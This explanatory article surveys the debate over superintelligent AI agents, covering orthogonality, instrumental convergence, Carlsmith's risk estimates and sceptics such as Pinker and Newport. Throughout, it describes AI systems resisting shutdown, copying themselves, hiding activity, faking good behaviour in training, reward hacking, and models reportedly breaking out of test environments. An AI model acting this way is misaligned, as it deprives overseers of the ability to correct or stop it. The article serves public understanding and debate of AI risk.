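# Are superintelligent AI agents a realistic threat or science fiction?

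## What superintelligence means and what the dispute is about

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would greatly exceed the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. No such system exists as of December 2026. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one and whether people could keep control of it.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. That year hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence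 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings.

### The main terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counts a machine as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about, according to Brookings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods, uses a stricter definition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A machine that greatly surpassed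 humans in nearly every field but was worse at humor would meet Bostrom's definition but not MIRI's.

Narrow superhuman ability means outperforming every human at one kind of task without being superior in general. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion but can't book a train ticket. Tim Rocktäschel, a scientist at Google DeepMind, told Live Science that AI has already reached this level in some areas, most notably chess and go. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, falls between narrow superhuman ability and superintelligence. It would roughly match people across a wide range of tasks, and could learn any desk job as a capable person could. A superintelligence would do every one of those jobs better than the specialist who holds it now.

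An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. If someone asks about trains to Edinburgh, a chatbot gives them a timetable, while an agent could open the booking site, compare fares, buy the ticket and add the journey to their calendar. An agent isn't necessarily very intelligent, and a very intelligent system may only answer questions, but most of the fear concerns agents that are also highly intelligent.

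*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told 1,000 agents to write a computer-checkable proof of a famous theorem. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment without internet access. It wrote part of the proof, ran a program that checked each step, and submitted the result to a shared store. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and all of them used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log what they had finished. The team took 28.7 hours, and no researcher steered it, but Anthropic had supplied a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier version of the proof.

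An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its future. A computer failure that shut every bank in a country for a month would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the country would recover. People could all survive an existential catastrophe and still have no say in what happens to them. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers used almost the same definition, extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". More than half of them put the chance of this at 10% or higher, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

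Loss of control is a wider term that covers any situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It could be local and brief, as when a firm is unable to shut down a runaway agent for an afternoon and nobody outside the firm notices.

### Four claims that people run together

"Is superintelligence a threat?" sounds like a single question. "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much the question contains. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, recounts the darker of its endings. A superintelligent AI bides its time until its alignment looks like a solved problem, meaning that it seems to want what its makers want. It spreads factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Four things must hold for a story like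 this to come true:

- People can build a system far more capable than themselves.
- They will build it soon.
- The system would act against human interests.
- It could succeed, even if people tried to stop it.

The dispute over whether people can build such a system is partly about what intelligence is. Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing in AI progress makes it stop at the human level. Live Science reports objections, including that no human is highly capable across a wide range of tasks, so perhaps no single model can be either, and that the computing power required may be prohibitive.

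When superintelligence might arrive is a separate question from whether it is possible or dangerous. Live Science found expert predictions that ranged from "within this decade" to "never". Someone can believe that superintelligence is possible and would be extremely dangerous, yet not worry much about it this year. Brookings took roughly that view in July 2025, partly because it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That reason no longer holds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments count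 only against claims about the speed and scale of change, not against claims about the direction in which AI is heading. A late arrival would give people longer to prepare, but it would not make the system itself any safer.

The claim that a superintelligence would act against human interests assumes misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It does not assume that the system hates anyone. Similarly, a school that rewards teachers for exam results may get teachers who drill pupils on old papers, which the school did not intend. The argument that misalignment in a superintelligence would be serious relies mainly on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents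 with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Rocktäschel expects superintelligence but doubts that misalignment would be so serious. He thinks superintelligence would follow AGI within perhaps a few years, but he also expects developers to find better safeguards and to use AI to oversee other AI, even when the supervised AI is stronger.

People also disagree about whether a superintelligence with bad aims could achieve them. Some accept that it might have such aims but think that locks, laws, armies and the slowness of physical work would hold it back. Others think that a large enough advantage in planning, persuasion and invention would let it get around all of these.

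Keeping the claims separate matters because their probabilities multiply. The chance that a superintelligence ever overpowers humanity is the chance that someone builds it, times the chance that it then acts against human interests, times the chance that it then succeeds. Someone who puts each step at 70% thinks every step is likely, yet the total is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90% for each step, the total is 73%. Two people can agree on most of the facts and still reach very different totals, because if any one step falls to 1%, the total cannot exceed 1%, whatever the other two are.

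### Whether a system must surpass people to be dangerous

All four claims concern a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. Someone could reject all four and still think AI agents are dangerous, because harm does not always depend on superior intelligence. A payroll clerk who misreads a tax rule gets a few payslips wrong before a colleague notices, but a program no more intelligent than the clerk can use the same error to underpay ten thousand people in a minute.

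Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents in a way that fits this example. They can work for longer than people and take in large bodies of information at once. They still make things up and are prone to reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. Existing institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. None of this bears on whether superintelligence is possible, so evidence against superintelligence cannot settle questions about these agents.

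### Where AI agents stand in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in teams of a thousand, as in Anthropic's proof experiment. The best-known measure of their ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In March the best model's horizon was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. The plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks hard enough to challenge the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and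 colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new figure at about a working week. Agents do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents are unreliable even on shorter work. At OpenAI they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

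### How the dispute became public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but not fake. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as a sales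 pitch.

Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do about it.

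Later that month, two well-known writers took up the argument. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a co-author of "AI 2027" and has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, writing that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) apologised for any offence but still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which addressed Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker had written that any intelligent system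 is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last, and that a later one will eventually pass the human level. Pinker published a much longer response on 23 November.

### The three positions

Alexander and the MIRI researchers hold that AI agents far more capable than people could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Pinker and the computer scientist Cal Newport hold that AI brings real dangers but that the all-conquering superintelligence is a product of overactive imagination. A third position is that the dispute matters less than it seems, because people build AI to process more information than they can handle, and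 such a system can be dangerous before it surpasses human intelligence.

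## The case that superintelligent agents are a real threat

The argument that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe is a chain of five claims:

- AI can become far more capable than people, because nothing marks the human level as a ceiling.
- Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything.
- Most goals make resources and continued operation useful, so agents with very different goals could come into conflict with people over both.
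- Training shapes a system's behaviour without guaranteeing the goal behind it.
- The more capable side in a conflict tends to win.

### Why the human level need not be a ceiling

The human brain has tight physical limits. It has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compares these limits with what computers can do, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A modern chip goes through about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times the rate of a brain cell, and optical cables carry signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and software is much easier to copy than a brain.

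A pocket calculator has fast parts too, so fast parts alone don't make a system intelligent. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that the limits on human thought come from the brain and a machine would not share them. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just before AI reaches the human level. He adds that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events most accurately, often without special training in those skills. If each skill improved separately instead, progress might produce only a collection of narrow tools.

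### Why intelligence would not bring good goals with it

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard argument that a machine could be intelligent enough to outwit everyone without being wise enough not to harm them. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. Under his orthogonality thesis, an agent can use that skill for any goal. He imagines an AI whose only final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as catching the 7.40 train helps a commuter get to work.

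Greater intelligence would not necessarily change an AI's goals. A more intelligent pi calculator would find better ways to calculate pi, but it would not necessarily evaluate whether the digits were worth having. Carlsmith makes the same point with a program that tries to lose at chess. Extra intelligence would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

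One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. That would answer the objection, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that even if every fully rational being would act on moral truths, a system could plan very well yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

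The thesis is about what is possible "in principle", and Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book, stresses that he needs only the claim that a superintelligence *could* have fixed and overriding final goals. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

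The orthogonality thesis removes a reason not to worry, but it doesn't make bad goals likely. As Carlsmith points out, high intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice, even if nothing forces them to. The argument therefore needs the claims about training to show that something would go wrong.

### Why very different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he describes tendencies that he expects in almost any sufficiently advanced system, including self-protection and acquiring resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, is a robot that only plays chess. If the robot can foresee that being switched off would end its games, and it chooses whatever leads to the most chess, it has a reason to stop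 people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. It has a similar reason to copy itself onto other machines, and to take resources without regard for who gets hurt.

An agent also has a reason to protect its goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, this is about the worst thing that could happen, so the agent should resist any such change while it still can. This is a problem for people who hope to correct a faulty AI after switching it on, because the fault itself gives the system a reason to resist.

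Bostrom developed these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed continued operation, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as means that are useful for many goals. A modest goal may not remove the problem. Suppose an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, in case earlier checks were wrong. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing by using resources and has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

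Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find expansion worth the trouble if it has no easy way to gather resources or has equally powerful rivals. People behave similarly. Carlsmith observes that few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, how much power an agent seeks depends partly on how easily it could get it, so a system that seeks little power while it is weak might seek more once it is strong.

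Carlsmith also separates misalignment in general from the kind that could threaten everyone. Suppose engineers build an AI to supply electricity to two towns, and in certain storms it supplies only one. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system isn't trying to gain anything. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan the supply better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

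Carlsmith gives one early experimental example. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the game, although neither got any reward for touching them. The hiders locked ramps away before the seekers could reach them. He warns against reading too much into this, because the simulated world was very simple and the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

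### Why good behaviour in training may not reveal the goal

The previous two claims matter much more because developers cannot simply write the right goal into a modern AI system. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in a MIRI report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a system a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

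Carlsmith describes two ways training can go wrong. In the first, developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. For example, an AI steering a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Another AI, trained with human ratings to grasp an object, earned good ratings by placing its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

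In the second, the reward is exactly right and the system still learns the wrong goal. An AI trained to leave mazes might learn to find green arrows instead of exits if every exit in its training mazes has a green arrow beside it. It would behave just like an AI that had learned to find exits until it entered a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Human evolution may be another example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sex, status and safety, and who use contraception.

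It is also hard to tell from a capable agent's behaviour whether its goals are good. A driving examiner who watches a learner keep to the speed limit can't tell whether the learner cares about safety or just wants to pass. An AI that understood it was in training could likewise behave well in order to be released. Carlsmith treats this as a possibility, not a prediction. Developers can search for situations that expose a bad goal, and may learn to read goals from a system's internal workings, whereas evolution involved no such checks.

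### Why the more capable side might win

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. Many who fear superintelligence attribute this to human intelligence, and expect human survival to depend on a superintelligence's decisions in the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. AI systems could also eventually outnumber people, since they can copy themselves.

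Carlsmith finds the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. One uneducated person alone in a forest might do worse than a chimpanzee, so culture and technology must explain a good deal of human dominance. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans developed, while people can control much of how they build AI.

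A better reason for concern is that an agent can work against attempts to stop it. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist cleanup, a misaligned agent could conceal its activity, make backup copies, steal or earn money, and pay people to do physical work for it. Carlsmith also lists obstacles: chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and human defenders would have AI systems of their own. He therefore treats seeking power and getting it as separate steps.

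Scher and colleagues describe two ways a superintelligent agent could cause human extinction. It might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of doing something else, as builders kill animals when they clear a forest.

### Near-certainty and a more modest version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean this almost literally, but according to Scher and colleagues, the claim covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept that a safe superintelligence is possible, and that humanity will survive if nobody builds one too early.

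Much of the reasoning behind this confidence appears in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, an earlier written exchange between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares thinks that making an AI defer fully to people would require a mastery of its internal workings that nobody is close to having. He also expects danger to arrive abruptly. He writes that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. By the same logic, a small improvement in the quality of an AI's thinking might take it from harmless to unstoppable. Such an AI might, for instance, design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once, and hire people over the internet to make the first parts.

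Soares does not expect people to learn from smaller disasters. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not kill everyone, so a serious warning is unlikely. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, and cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he says has not led them to stop risky research on viruses.

Carlsmith disagrees on both points. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took many years to improve, and AI might develop the same way. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect an extreme worldwide reaction, including research bans. He finds the coronavirus example fairly compelling, but notes that much smaller nuclear accidents changed what governments did.

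A person can share Alexander's view without believing in microscopic killing machines or thinking that every attempt to control a superintelligence would fail. The steady improvement he pointed out to Pinker supports the claim that AI will pass the human level, but it doesn't show that the result would be hostile or unstoppable. He puts the risk at one in three at most, so he considers survival more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident, although their book makes a different kind of claim. He estimates the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while they say what would happen if someone built a superintelligence.

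The two views can lead to similar policies. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead an international ban on AI training that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the ban.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of each step. He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power nobody meant it to have. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and represent the world well enough to predict how gaining power would help those plans. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because such a system could still be worse than people at many things.

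Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the product so far.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
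| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that premise 2 is false because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work that seems to need a planning agent. He gave premise 3 a 40% chance because he expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but also thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that testing would catch many problems. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and that damage on this scale is far less severe than humanity losing power. Premise 6 is not quite certain, because AI systems that took over could conceivably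 create a good future.

Changing one number changes the total in proportion. Someone who believes the systems in premise 1 are certain to arrive gets 7.9%. Raising only premise 3, from 40% to 80%, doubles the total to about 10%. Also raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% doubles it again, to about 21%. Someone who thinks people would almost always regain control, and so puts premise 5 at 4%, gets about 0.5%.

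When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the six premises. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there.

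### Whether multiplying the steps understates the risk

Soares agrees with most of the structure of Carlsmith's argument but thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps lowers the final estimate, because people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme numbers. If they give each step 50%, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce about 1.6%, even if both versions describe the same events. Soares noticed the effect in his own estimates, which were 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for the six-step one.

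Part of the problem is that the premises are connected. In a world where companies release dangerous AI despite the risks, governments probably also respond badly when something goes wrong. Anyone who assumes the early premises are true should therefore raise their probability for the later ones, perhaps to 90% or more, and people tend not to raise it enough.

A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's total leaves out a system released by accident, one that a laboratory builds out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and a less advanced system that seeks power anyway. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason, but he would add only a percentage point or two. He doubts that the missing routes make up as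 much as half of the risk, and even if they did, the total would be only about 10%.

Soares suggests breaking the case for survival into steps too. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%, which makes catastrophe look likely. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three. He also thinks some predictions really do need many things to go a certain way. For example, the chance that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should come out very low, however the steps are arranged.

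### The links that carry the most weight

In the three-step version, Carlsmith and Soares differ most on the last step. Carlsmith's probabilities were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares's were 85%, 95% and 95%, which make his overall probability about 17 times as high. His greater confidence that the technology will arrive by 2070 accounts for a factor of only 1.3. His greater confidence that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive accounts for a factor of 2.7. His greater confidence that such dangerous systems, once in use, would disempower humanity accounts for a factor of almost 5.

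People who already take the danger seriously disagree mainly about whether training can produce safe goals and whether people could stop a system that had bad ones. Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the lack of a ceiling on intelligence at the human level settles those questions. The lack of a ceiling matters more in the argument with sceptics such as Pinker, who regard superintelligence as imaginary.

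## The case that superintelligence is an overactive imagination

People who call superintelligence imaginary may mean that the idea is confused, that nobody knows how to build such a system, or that the story is a myth that benefits the people who tell it. These claims need different answers because they don't all rule superintelligence out. A confused idea can never come true, but engineers may eventually learn to build something they don't know how to build today, and a story can still be true even if it benefits the people who tell it.

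### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker mainly objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity. In a passage of his open letter that Alexander quotes, he calls this "an underdeveloped conception of intelligence" that puts animals, dull people, bright people and AI on a single scale, with an all-knowing superintelligence at the top. On this view, developers could reach the top by adding more intelligence. Pinker replies that an intelligent system is a mechanism, and that any mechanism solves some problems well and others badly.

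He had made the same point in 2022, in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker asked what mechanisms would make up a superintelligence. According to New Savanna (2022), a blog that followed the exchange, he thought Aaronson was offering "superpowers" instead. Anyone can list what Superman does, such as flying and seeing through walls, without describing a body that could do it. "Better than people at everything" likewise names a result without describing a machine that could achieve it. Pinker also asked who would care whether the best AI driver made a good babysitter.

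He also argues that a mind can work out the consequences of what it already knows, but can learn new facts about the world only through observation and experiment. A chemist who invents a drug can't tell by thought alone whether it damages the liver after five years of use, and a machine that thought a million times faster would still need a trial to find out.

Other sceptics doubt that anyone can measure intelligence well enough to say that a machine has more of it. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence, for the purposes of testing, was whatever the tests tested. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the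 social impact of AI at Stanford, compares intelligence to beauty or virtue. He points out that a machine can pass the bar exam, which largely tests recall of the law, without being competent to practise law.

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, on the site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski suggested that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, so that a mind far beyond it would be crippled by despair or lost in contemplation. He also argued that people overrate individual minds. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip, because their ability depends on factories, suppliers and other people's knowledge. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), where he regards superintelligence as something collective that has existed for thousands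 of years.

These arguments are stronger against an all-knowing machine than against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which only has to greatly outperform people in nearly every field. Athletic ability isn't a single quantity either, since sprinting and shot-putting favour different bodies, yet one decathlete can beat another in all ten events. A superintelligence could similarly be a collection of mechanisms, each better than people at its own job. Alexander's reply that each generation of models improves on the last doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. An AI system would also start out within an existing civilisation, unlike the chip designers on the desert island.

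Kaplan also argues that self-improvement can't go on forever. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. This example doesn't show that the limit on intelligence is near the human level, though, and the browser became a hundred times faster before coming close to its own limit. Even Cegłowski, when he sets out the premises he means to attack, sees no reason in principle to think that people are anywhere near the limit on intelligence.

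### The missing innovations

Newport does not know whether superintelligence is possible. In September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees wrote that AI could kill billions of people, he answered, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He thinks that if they are possible, developers still lack many key technical innovations and won't get them by scaling up large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He stresses that AI is a much wider field. Programs that beat people at games, predict the shapes of proteins or drive cars have very little to do with language models.

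An earlier post, Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), compares the debate about controlling superintelligence to a talk at a bioethics conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why the speaker expected anyone to clone one. Newport thinks many AI safety researchers skipped the equivalent question. In his account, they spent years asking what would happen *if* a rogue AI existed, then began asking what would happen *when* it existed, after ChatGPT came out and made anything seem possible.

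People who predict superintelligence usually say it would come about through recursive self-improvement. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" because it leaves the hard part to a machine that nobody has built yet. As evidence, he said in 2025 that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than simple demonstration programs. OpenAI's research agents have since made that evidence outdated, but they work on well-defined tasks under human direction, so Newport can still doubt that AI will invent what superintelligence still requires.

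In a comment on the Tyrannosaurus post, a safety researcher with the same doubts about language models argued that human brains can do things these models can't, and must do them by some method that researchers could one day discover and run on faster hardware. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and disagreed mainly about whether it would take 5 years or 15, he wrote, it would make sense to talk about fences. Another reader objected that a physical process can be extremely hard to copy. Mind-reading, for example, should also be possible in theory, but it doesn't look close.

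Yann LeCun rejects language models as a route to superintelligence but still expects machines to surpass people. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world, and he wants to build systems that learn one from video and other sensory data. He expects this to take new ideas and many years, and thinks engineers can build limits into such systems as they develop them. If he is right, the failure of language models would delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

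The lack of a blueprint also counts less against superintelligence than it would against a proposed bridge or a cloned dinosaur. Language models acquired most of their skills through training rather than deliberate design, often to their developers' surprise, so a new ability can arrive before anyone can explain how to build it. Newport's challenge still applies to confident dates, because anyone who says that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 is extrapolating from past progress, not working from a plan.

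### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect slow change that people can manage. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, because both transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. In a follow-up that September, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

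Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a firm may need years to reorganise its work around it. Electric generators did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. People have good reason to move even more slowly where mistakes can kill. American hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

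They also argue that people can control a very capable system without outwitting it, mainly by limiting how much power they give it. Engineers can restrict the files and accounts it can reach, install automatic cut-offs, and monitor and audit what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI literal-minded enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail at much simpler jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

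This reasoning depends on people encountering dangerous systems gradually, through products they choose to adopt. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Slow adoption offered no protection because the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. The aftermath fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. According to Kaplan, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws the model had used.

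### Who benefits from the story

Other critics focus less on the technology than on why so many people believe in superintelligence. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that this belief gives power to the companies building AI. Their leaders, he says, attract investment and avoid democratic oversight by warning of catastrophe and presenting themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it. He notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That timeline is short enough to justify spending now, but too long for anyone to be held accountable for the prediction.

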